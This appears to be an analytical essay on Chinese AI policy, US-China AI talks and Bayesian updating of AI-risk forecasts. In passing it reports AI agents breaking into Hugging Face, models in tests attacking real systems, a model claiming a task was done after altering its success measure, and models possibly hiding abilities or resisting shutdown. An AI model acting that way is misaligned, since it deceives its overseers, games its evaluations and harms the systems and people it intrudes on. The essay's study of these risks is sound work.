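Forecasters should give the plans the most weight when estimating deployment, because past plans were a fairly good guide to where the state would put money and attention. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) describes the planning agency and the industry ministry as the part of the bureaucracy pushing for speed, and says Chinese industrial policy aims for fast adoption as well as fast model development. Those who assumed that China would adopt AI slowly should raise their estimates of adoption, while allowing that officials may overcount it.

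Wider use of AI probably lowers risk if progress is gradual and raises it if progress is sudden. Engineers learn about faults by watching people use a product, so a country that puts millions of mediocre agents to work may discover dangerous behaviour before agents are strong enough to cause a disaster. The article on 虎嗅 compares this approach to building the dam as the water rises. It argues that the approach fails once AI improves itself, because the danger would grow faster than people could respond and automation would make them worse at noticing it.

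### Warnings

Many people in China find doomsday warnings remote and Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Beijing could respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. Some confidence in these controls is justified, since central regulators restricted the agent OpenClaw in state bodies within weeks. But a blackout wouldn't help against a model that people abroad had already copied, or one that hid its abilities until the country depended on it.

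Lee thinks China's frontier-risk specialists have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. State security minister Chen Yixin's September essay lists six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, which includes the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. Frontier specialists may gain some influence through TC260's framework. The framework is voluntary, but law scholar Wen Yuheng told the television programme 新闻1+1 that regulators can judge companies against it.

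In September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government agreed to slow down, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". A forecaster who thought Beijing ignored these risks should become slightly more optimistic, but one who already expected Chinese officials to manage a crisis competently has no reason to.

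### Updating on one clause

The race estimate is easier to work through with numbers. Every input in this example is illustrative.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that the Chinese state will start a crash programme for AGI by 2028, then finds only a single undated clause on the subject in the Five-Year Plan. If the plan would contain so little 40 percent of the time when a programme was coming and 80 percent of the time when none was, the likelihood ratio is 0.5.

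The calculation uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

Old odds = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429

New odds = 0.429 × 0.5 = 0.214

New chance = 0.214 / 1.214 = about 18 percent

But a government that wanted to keep its programme secret would publish the same dull clause. If the drafters would write such a clause 72 percent of the time when a programme was on the way, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 and the forecast falls only to about 28 percent.

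The choice between 0.5 and 0.9 is really a judgement about secrecy. Let *s* be the chance that the state would keep a crash programme out of its published plans. In that case the text would look the same either way, for a ratio of 1. If the state were open about the programme, the drafters would almost certainly write more, for a ratio of perhaps 0.1. Together:

Likelihood ratio = *s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*)

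The ratio is about 0.5 if *s* is 45 percent and about 0.9 if *s* is 90 percent. A large programme is hard to hide from people who track chips and researchers, but easy to leave out of a plan. A ratio of about 0.7 therefore seems reasonable, which lowers the forecast to 23 percent.

Signs of a programme are missing from other places besides the plan, but the six missing signs aren't separate pieces of evidence, because a leadership that wanted secrecy would hide the date, the budget and the coordinating body together. Treating them as separate, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 each, would give a combined ratio of 1/64 and wrongly push the forecast below 1 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that a programme would leave no public sign at all, the combined ratio can't be lower than 0.2, and the forecast can't fall below about 8 percent however many signs are missing.

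### From the race to the total

Now suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if there is a crash programme and 5 percent if there isn't. With *p* as the chance of a programme:

Total risk = 10% × *p* + 5% × (1 − *p*) = 5% + 5% × *p*

| | Before reading the plan | Ratio of 0.5 | Ratio of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash programme | 30% | 18% | 28% |
| Total risk of catastrophe | 6.5% | 5.9% | 6.4% |

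In the middle column, the race estimate falls by two fifths, but the total risk falls by less than a tenth. Most of the risk in this forecast does not depend on a Chinese programme, because American companies are building powerful AI and criminals can misuse it either way. A programme adds five percentage points of risk, so lowering its probability by twelve points removes 0.6 points. Even if it were certain that there would never be a programme, the total would still be 5 percent.

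The forecast will change more for someone who thinks a race is far more dangerous. If catastrophe were 30 percent likely with a programme and still 5 percent without one, the total risk would fall from 12.5 to about 9.4 percent. The texts therefore matter most to people who believe a race is the main source of danger.

The other three parts of the forecast affect total risk through the 10 and 5 percent figures, and a small increase in those figures is enough to cancel the reduction. If wider deployment persuades the same forecaster to raise both by a tenth, to 11 and 5.5 percent, total risk returns to about 6.5 percent.

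The race estimate can still matter a great deal for decisions. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes a common argument in AI safety discussions: America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The claim that China won't slow down is a forecast, and Thompson says that people in the industry often defend it after admitting they aren't China experts.

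Under the dangerous-race payoffs worked out earlier, racing was the better choice only if Beijing was more than 50 percent likely to race. A likelihood ratio of 0.5 would move a reader who starts at 60 percent to 43 percent, so this small piece of evidence would change that reader's decision. A reader who starts at 30 percent is already below the threshold and would make the same decision as before.

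Overestimating Chinese progress can also do harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that leaders who wrongly believe they are in an arms race may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely, and notes evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress in the past. It recommends using intelligence resources to measure that progress, for instance by tracking Chinese data centres' electricity use through grid data. Such measurements would be much better evidence than a clause in an official plan, because even a secret programme would need electricity.

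### Are the Chinese warnings independent evidence?

Chinese warnings about AI could also raise a forecast, if Chinese experts have seen the danger for themselves. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a serious loss of control at 10 percent and then reads the warnings in *Qiushi* and TC260's framework. If their writers had reached that view from their own evidence, the warnings might be twice as likely in a world where the danger is real, and a ratio of 2 raises the forecast to 18 percent. If they mostly repeated Western warnings that the forecaster had already counted, the ratio might be 1.1, which gives 11 percent. (These inputs are invented too.)

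Treating copied warnings as independent evidence inflates a forecast more with each copy. Counting five Chinese warnings at a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise a forecast from 10 to 78 percent. Counting them at 1.1 each would raise it to 15 percent, which is still too high if the later warnings copied the earlier ones.

There's plenty of evidence of copying. In September 2026 the American news outlet Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The state-run *Global Times* summarised the report, and Guangming Online, also state-run, carried the summary. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates it into English. The warning appeared in three publications and two languages, but it was still the opinion of the same three people.

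The Party's own commentators openly draw on Western sources. On 24 July 2026 求是网, the website of *Qiushi*, published a commentary by Zhong Yan on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Zhong Yan takes the facts from OpenAI's own account. To explain how a system without malice could do harm, Zhong Yan borrows Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up more and more of the Earth. For an estimate of the danger, Zhong Yan cites Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, who said in Shanghai in 2025 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI getting completely out of control.

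Zhong Yan also quotes Elon Musk warning of the danger and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, disputing it, then concludes that more and more people see the risk as real. The authorities cited on both sides are Western, but Zhong Yan draws non-Western political conclusions, blaming American policy for paying too little attention to safety and European policy for regulating too strictly, and insisting that the answer is never to refuse to develop AI.

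Hinton's figure may also have become more alarming as others repeated it. In an October interview with 澎湃新闻, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) ("If AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, credits the number to Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. If this is the same estimate, the interview gives only the top of the range and replaces "out of control" with "destroying humanity". Miailhe also praises TC260's framework for recognising loss of control. An expert can therefore bring a Western warning to China and later report that Chinese sources agree with it, and a forecaster who counts both will count one idea twice.

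Qing Yuan cites no source for the November warning on 求是网 about human survival. The warning describes an intelligence explosion in which AI acquires its own goals, an idea that Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed, but the lack of a citation doesn't prove that Qing Yuan got it from them. Chinese specialists may have told the editors about their own tests. A forecaster who can't tell where the warning came from should probably use a likelihood ratio much closer to 1.1 than to 2.

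Some Chinese evidence is original. In CAICT's own tests, for example, some models attacked real systems. Ma Xingjun of Fudan University described a similar finding in an interview that 科学网, a Chinese science news site, carried in September 2026. In Ma's research on self-improving systems, an AI sometimes reported that it had finished a task when it had instead changed the measure of success. Ma still considers doomsday talk exaggerated and AI essentially a tool.

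These results deserve more weight than a commentary that quotes Hinton, at least for the claim that today's models cheat on their tests. But they aren't fully independent of the American results, because Chinese and American developers build models in similar ways. They are also stronger evidence about whether models misbehave now than about whether a future model could escape control altogether.

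Forecasters should treat arguments differently from testimony. In a dialogue in 人民日报 (2026), the Party's newspaper, Zeng Yi argues that training a model on people's feedback will probably not work for superintelligence, and that it would be better to go a little slower and make the foundations safe. Western researchers have made the same argument about feedback, so Zeng's view shouldn't count as independent support for it. But readers can judge the reasoning for themselves, and good reasoning should count regardless of who thought of it first.

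### How Western forecasts reach Chinese readers

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) analyses 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western works on AI safety: *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027* and Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology". All four appeared to be freely accessible in China. *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay each drew more than 20 articles and probably over a million readers, while *Superintelligence Strategy* drew six articles.

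Of the 61 sources, 85 percent took no position on what they described. The analysis calls the general pattern serious and sympathetic, but a neutral summary shows only that an editor expected people to read it. Individual readers on the question-and-answer site Zhihu were more divided. Some treated *AI 2027* as a serious forecast, some called it half science fiction, and many objected to how it portrayed China.

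Only 43 percent of the Chinese sources mentioned the rivalry with America, though it is central to all four works. AI Era, a popular technology account, published a timeline of *AI 2027* that left out China, and this version reached both Sina Finance and the state outlet The Paper within a day or so of the original. A financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. According to AI Frontiers, individual writers and editors probably made these cuts without orders from the state. An earlier study of the *AI 2027* coverage also attributed the omissions to self-censorship.

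Several of the first articles about *AI 2027* said it had 76 pages, though it has 71, which suggests that their writers were copying one another.

These omissions also affect the race estimate. If editors remove the rivalry from articles about superintelligence, its absence from Chinese media is poor evidence that people in China aren't thinking about it. A forecaster who planned to treat that absence as a sign of restraint should give it a likelihood ratio close to one.

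More Western material will reach Chinese readers, because some volunteers are now translating it. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) names several of these projects, including Thoughts Memo and Babel Translation, and hopes they will help prepare for an international pause in AI development. If these projects succeed, Chinese warnings will become more common and even less independent of Western ones.

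Borrowed warnings can still change what China does. According to research by Matt Sheehan that AI Frontiers cites, Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers study foreign debates and bring them into the process of writing regulations. Chan (2026) offers a precedent in *How China became climate-pilled*, arguing that Chinese policymakers came to believe in the danger of climate change around the late 2000s and have acted on it since. Chan's evidence is that the government is trying to move away from coal, which would make little sense if it cared only about secure energy supplies, because China has plenty of coal.

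Climate policy also helped China build profitable industries, and restraining AI may bring no equivalent reward. Still, Chan's example shows why the same commentary needs two different likelihood ratios. When Zhong Yan repeats Hinton's number, a forecaster learns almost nothing new about whether AI will escape control, but does learn that editors at the Party's theory journal were willing to print it. Their willingness is evidence about how officials will respond, and for that estimate a ratio of 1.5 or even 2 might be fair.

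### What should raise the estimate?

So far the Chinese texts have mostly lowered the forecast or left it alone. Three developments should push it up.

One is the mass use of agents. In the preface to its 2026 framework, TC260 describes AI tools moving quickly from a few specialist settings to the general public, and the AI Plus targets encourage this spread. If, to use invented numbers, one agent in ten million caused a serious incident each year, 20 million agents would cause two incidents and 500 million would cause fifty. Agents would have to become 25 times as reliable to keep the number steady. This calculation leaves out agents that act together. Miailhe warned in the interview with 澎湃新闻 that thousands of them might coordinate on tasks nobody gave them, faster than people could supervise.

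Open weights should also affect a risk forecast. Zhou Li, in a September 2026 essay for a Chinese reading club, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is only one test, and broader comparisons still put open models well behind on hacking, but anyone can now download GLM-5.3.

China's strategists also have reasons to keep supporting the release of open models, which can help win over foreign developers and poorer countries. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares this approach to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. A forecaster should expect strong open models to keep coming and raise the estimate of misuse, with some allowance for defenders, who can use the models too.

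The last is a later decision to race. The worked example treated the 30 percent as a single possibility, but a plan approved in March 2026 could only reflect intentions that already existed. A forecaster could split the 30 percent into a 10 percent chance that the leadership had already decided on a programme and a 20 percent chance that it would decide later, after some shock. The plan's clause is evidence only about the first. With a ratio of 0.5 for that part, the overall chance of a programme falls from 30 percent to about 26 percent, instead of to 18 percent.

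Companies started talking about superintelligence before the state did. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) points to Alibaba's public embrace of the goal. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match or surpass his own work within a year. Liu writes that holding back would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He also distrusts Anthropic and wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone.

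That is one engineer's view, and engineers don't decide state policy. But Rendall and colleagues fear that the same reasoning could draw the Chinese government into a race it hadn't wanted.

Censorship might be an early sign of such a turn. One ending of *AI 2027* includes a revolution in China, yet people there could read the scenario without special software in 2025. If the leadership decided AGI was a matter of national survival, it would probably want more control over what people read about AGI. If censors blocked foreign forecasts of superintelligence and newspapers began discussing the subject in identical phrases, a forecaster would have good reason to raise the race estimate again.

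## How should governance proposals change?

Western proposals for governing advanced AI also depend on forecasts of what China will do. Some supporters assume that Beijing won't cooperate and conclude that the United States has to win the race or keep the best chips out of Chinese hands. Others think that threats can deter Beijing, or that it will agree to a binding limit.

Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, assumed that China wouldn't cooperate. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he placed a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linking to a five-point plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Later that year he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes deterring bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. The two positions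 are compatible, since a country can try to stay ahead while threatening anyone who tries to catch up too suddenly.

RealClearWire's opinion piece *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) urges Trump to negotiate directly with China to prevent a race to "dangerous superintelligence". *AI 2040*, a scenario in which both governments agree to delay superintelligence for a decade, works out such a deal in much more detail.

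### What Chinese officials ask for

Chinese officials want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. The ministry's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Neither statement commits China to limiting what its companies may build.

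In the journal of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Li Yan, the strategist at a state-linked institute who recommends agreed "red lines", calls the UN the most universal, representative and authoritative platform. Li points to a 2025 General Assembly resolution to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. Qing Yuan is less confident, and concedes in a November essay on 求是网 that the UN has struggled to coordinate the many competing forums.

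China also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, and it opened in Shanghai a year later. Qing Yuan presents it as an answer to requests from the "Global South", the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and lists it alongside the UN as a place to align strategies, rules and technical standards. The essay does not describe it as having any power to inspect anyone or limit what they build.

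Self-interest explains part of this preference. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. Chinese officials class China as a developing country, so in this comparison it is grouped with countries that have no large models. China probably expects more support in a forum where those countries have votes.

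Qing Yuan objects to governments that bypass the UN to form exclusive clubs, but the objection is probably to clubs that leave China out. Xi spent much of 2026 discussing AI with one other government, and Li recommends "small cooperation" as a way to build larger arrangements.

Chinese complaints about export controls should be treated with similar care. Qing Yuan blames the controls for splitting the AI supply chain and destroying trust, and argues that this lack of trust prevents cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. But China also uses export controls, and had suspended its own on rare earths and critical minerals only until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

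Two other positions would make a treaty difficult. Chinese leaders support open models, but any strict limit would have to cover the release of the most capable models' weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Qing Yuan also defends each country's right to choose how it governs AI and opposes a single regulatory template, but inspectors need some common template to know what to look for.

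Finally, Qing Yuan would start with easy subjects such as disaster relief, and build trust through projects with visible results before attempting anything harder. This is ordinary diplomatic advice, but it may be too slow for AI. If a joint flood-warning project took two years and talks on dangerous AI could start only afterwards, they would begin at the end of 2028, by which time some forecasters expect AI to be doing most AI research.

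### What MIRI infers

MIRI, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, published its collection of Chinese statements in July 2026. It concludes that China has signalled "a willingness to engage" since at least 2017 and that China's government and prominent figures show a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI".

Seven of the memo's twelve entries come from Chinese officials or documents the government issued or signed, and the other five come from scientists, scholars and China's AI safety association. Several are stronger than the usual diplomatic language. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that people must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an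 obvious danger that people ignore. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

The nuclear agreement is the most useful of these, because it names one thing that AI must not do and an American president accepted it too. The rest are good evidence that Chinese officials will take part in talks, but not that China would accept what MIRI wants, since none of the twelve entries contains an offer to stop or slow development. When Amodei and others called for a slowdown two months later, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea.

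MIRI's starting date is also weakly supported. Its source for 2017 is the State Council's AI plan of that year, which is probably also the basis for OpenAI's warning that the Party meant to overtake America by 2030. If the same plan can support a story about either cooperation or a race, it shouldn't move a forecaster far towards either.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. After the May meeting in Beijing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two governments would hold AI talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they agreed in Washington to continue the talks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word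 for word. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI.

The record of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is much less clear. According to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed to write AI safety rules together. English-language reports quoted him as saying "joint guardrails", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum guardrails". BigGo also reports that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. Nobody has published a list of the guardrails.

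Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the most specific account in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said both governments accept that people must be involved before either launches a major military operation, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting includes one sentence from Xi on AI. He said China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The sentence comes last in a paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs, deportations and telephone fraud. Xinhua reported nothing about guardrails, joint rules or military decisions. It reported that Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy,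 as an area for closer cooperation.

In September, Xinhua reported three sentences from Xi on AI, including one saying that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. The drop to one sentence in Shenzhen may mean little, because the September talks were part of a state visit and the Shenzhen meeting took place alongside a regional summit. The missing content matters more. Both governments put the incident channel in writing, but only the American side has described guardrails or a promise about military decisions. A forecaster should treat the channel as agreed, but the guardrails as a claim by Trump, who may believe Xi agreed to them or may want others to believe it.

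Even if Xi agreed to Bessent's version, it would change little. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The word "major" leaves out smaller operations, and a person can approve the launch of an operation in which software then picks every target. The *PLA Daily* has insisted for eight years that a human commander makes the final decision, so the Chinese military could accept the promise without changing what it does.

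### Testing the proposals

The assumption behind Wang's advertisement is too strong. A government that has agreed to three rounds of talks and an incident channel is willing to cooperate on something, even if only where it gives up little.

The case for chip controls doesn't assume that Beijing is racing. Controls slow Chinese AI development either way, and they don't require Beijing's agreement. Qing Yuan's complaints do suggest that controls reduce cooperation. But the essay came out on 16 November, the same day the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, and Xi still met Trump three days later. So far the controls haven't stopped Beijing from talking, though they may limit the subjects it will discuss.

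Loosening the controls might also win less goodwill than China's complaints suggest. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and Bessent says they have ordered few while China tries to build its own. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that licensed chips still weren't selling. Bessent has an interest in arguing that the controls work. Still, if China objects to American restrictions but leaves the permitted chips unbought, it probably wants to stop depending on American suppliers whatever US policy is.

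Deterrence by sabotage would need each side to know when the other was close to a dangerous breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise, so governments may disagree about who is ahead. Governments might also mistake an accident for an attack. If a fire shut down a large Chinese data centre during a crisis, officers in Beijing would want to know quickly whether the Americans had caused it. Supporters of deterrence should therefore want the incident channel to work before any government announces which projects it would attack.

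A binding limit would require the most of China and has the least support in the Chinese texts. Qing Yuan calls for safety limits that nobody may cross, but also for giving industry room to experiment, and doesn't propose a cap on what AI can do or a ban on building it until a set date. Supporters of a treaty can fairly cite the Chinese texts as a reason to open negotiations, but not as evidence of China's consent.

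Washington is currently at least as large an obstacle as Beijing. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two had taken much the same positions at the White House in September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Proposals that deal mostly with how to bring Beijing into negotiations address the wrong problem first. Xi may feel free to speak warmly about regulation because he expects Trump to refuse it.

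### Where the positions overlap

In September the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the working groups it set up could help keep disputes from escalating. The table lists the subjects where both sides have said enough for officials to begin work.

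| Subject | On record from both governments | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warning | A bilateral channel for AI incidents | A definition of an incident, and a deadline for reporting one |
| Emergency contacts | Faster work on military crisis communications | Named offices that will answer |
| Loss-of-control testing | Talks on the risks of AI | Shared tests and exchanged results |
| Human control of weapons | No AI control of nuclear weapons (2024) | An agreed text on other weapons |

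Incident warning is the furthest along, and Qing Yuan's essay unintentionally provides an agenda for it. Qing Yuan complains that countries have no common rules on how to report software flaws, how serious a flaw must be before anyone acts, or when to make it public. According to the essay, flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and poor information-sharing delayed the response. American officials could accept nearly all of this. TC260's emergency guide already sorts AI incidents by type and severity, so a first meeting could compare that list with an American one and agree on which levels require a call.

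Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Beijing would first need to know whether it was under attack. A call within an hour that identified the company, the model and how to block it would answer that question and make Beijing less suspicious of the United States. The example is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into an American-run company in July.

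A joint drill for such a call might fit Qing Yuan's advice to begin with disaster relief. China's national emergency plan already covers AI security incidents, so officials on both sides could present the drill as practice for a new kind of disaster. That would follow the Chinese order of subjects without delaying the important one for years.

Testing for loss of control is easier to share than it looks, because many of the best Chinese models are open. American and British testers can download them and check whether they resist shutdown or hide their abilities, without Beijing's permission. Chinese government researchers have run similar tests. The two groups could compare methods on the same open models and see whether their tests agree, without revealing secrets. Neither could test the other's unreleased models this way, and those are probably the most dangerous.

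### Where they conflict

Chips remain the largest dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disagreements left after the meeting. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If the United States offers to cooperate on safety while promising to stay ahead, Beijing could easily read that as an offer to lock in the American lead.

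The dispute over chips makes verification harder too. Anyone checking a limit on training would want to count advanced chips and find out who uses them. Export controls give Chinese buyers a reason to hide that information, and they push Chinese companies towards domestic chips that outsiders know less about. Supporters of both chip controls and a verified treaty should say which they would give up if they can't have both. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might one day help to monitor arms control agreements, but a treaty negotiated now can't rely on that.

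The last conflict is over who writes the rules. China wants the UN at the centre and Trump rejects global regulation, so the two governments are likely to settle for bilateral arrangements that neither describes as a model for others. Such arrangements would probably be fine for incident warnings, but they would work badly for open models, which spread to every country, and for agents running on servers in places that neither government controls.

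### Does the cooperative language only buy time?

Sceptics think self-interest explains everything China has offered. China's best models are some months behind America's and its companies are short of chips, so a delay agreed by both sides would hurt the United States more. China would therefore call for coordination whether or not it feared losing control of AI. It would also want standing among poorer countries, and a new organisation in Shanghai and speeches about the UN are an easy way to get it. Meanwhile its companies could keep working, and its diplomats might learn a good deal about American systems from a dialogue on risks.

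The record fits this explanation fairly well. Stan reports that the guardrail talks in May ended without a signed agreement. The main Chinese requests, such as an end to export controls and more technology sharing, would all benefit China. Even analysts who think China's safety experts are sincere believe the government backs them mostly to get a seat in international discussions.

Chinese scholars have set their own test. Before the May summit, CGAIG, the Fudan centre that publishes Li Yan's journal, asked in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) whether China and the US could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management, and whether later meetings would confirm it. By that standard, September brought real progress, because an agreement to talk became an agreement to build something. November added no detail that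 both governments have confirmed.

Speeches like these barely change a forecast, while a step that requires real sacrifice can change it a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing would accept real limits in return for American ones. If a willing government makes cooperative speeches 95 percent of the time and an unwilling one 90 percent of the time, hearing such a speech raises the estimate only to 31 percent. Now suppose that a willing government has a 40 percent chance of taking the harder step in a given year, and an unwilling one has a 5 percent chance. Seeing that step raises the estimate to 77 percent, while a year without it lowers the estimate only to about 21 percent.

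Several steps would be costly enough to answer the sceptics:

- Chinese officials report a serious incident through the channel before foreign researchers or journalists find it.
- Regulators publish the results of loss-of-control tests on named Chinese models, including the embarrassing ones.
- The promised AI law requires tests for dangerous abilities, and covers models that companies use only internally.
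- Beijing holds back the open release of a leading model for safety reasons, for users at home as well as abroad.
- China lets foreign inspectors check a data centre in return for the same right in the United States.

These tests of whether China fears losing control of AI vary in strength. Reporting an incident would embarrass the government but do it little other harm, so it could happen soon. Holding back a leading open model would lose China users and influence and contradict its public support for openness, so it would be strong evidence. Accepting inspection would be the strongest evidence, but refusing it would show little, because a government frightened of losing control of AI might still turn inspectors away in case they were spies.

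Chinese officials have the same problem with American statements. The United States agreed to a dialogue on risks in September, tightened chip rules in November and says that its companies must keep their lead, so a sceptic in Beijing could argue that American safety talk is also a way to gain time. The United States could easily respond by being the first to report an incident through the channel, since American AI agents have already caused some worth reporting.

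Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Both governments could publish the same text there, defining an incident, naming the offices that will answer and setting a deadline for reporting. That would be more useful than another promise of guardrails.
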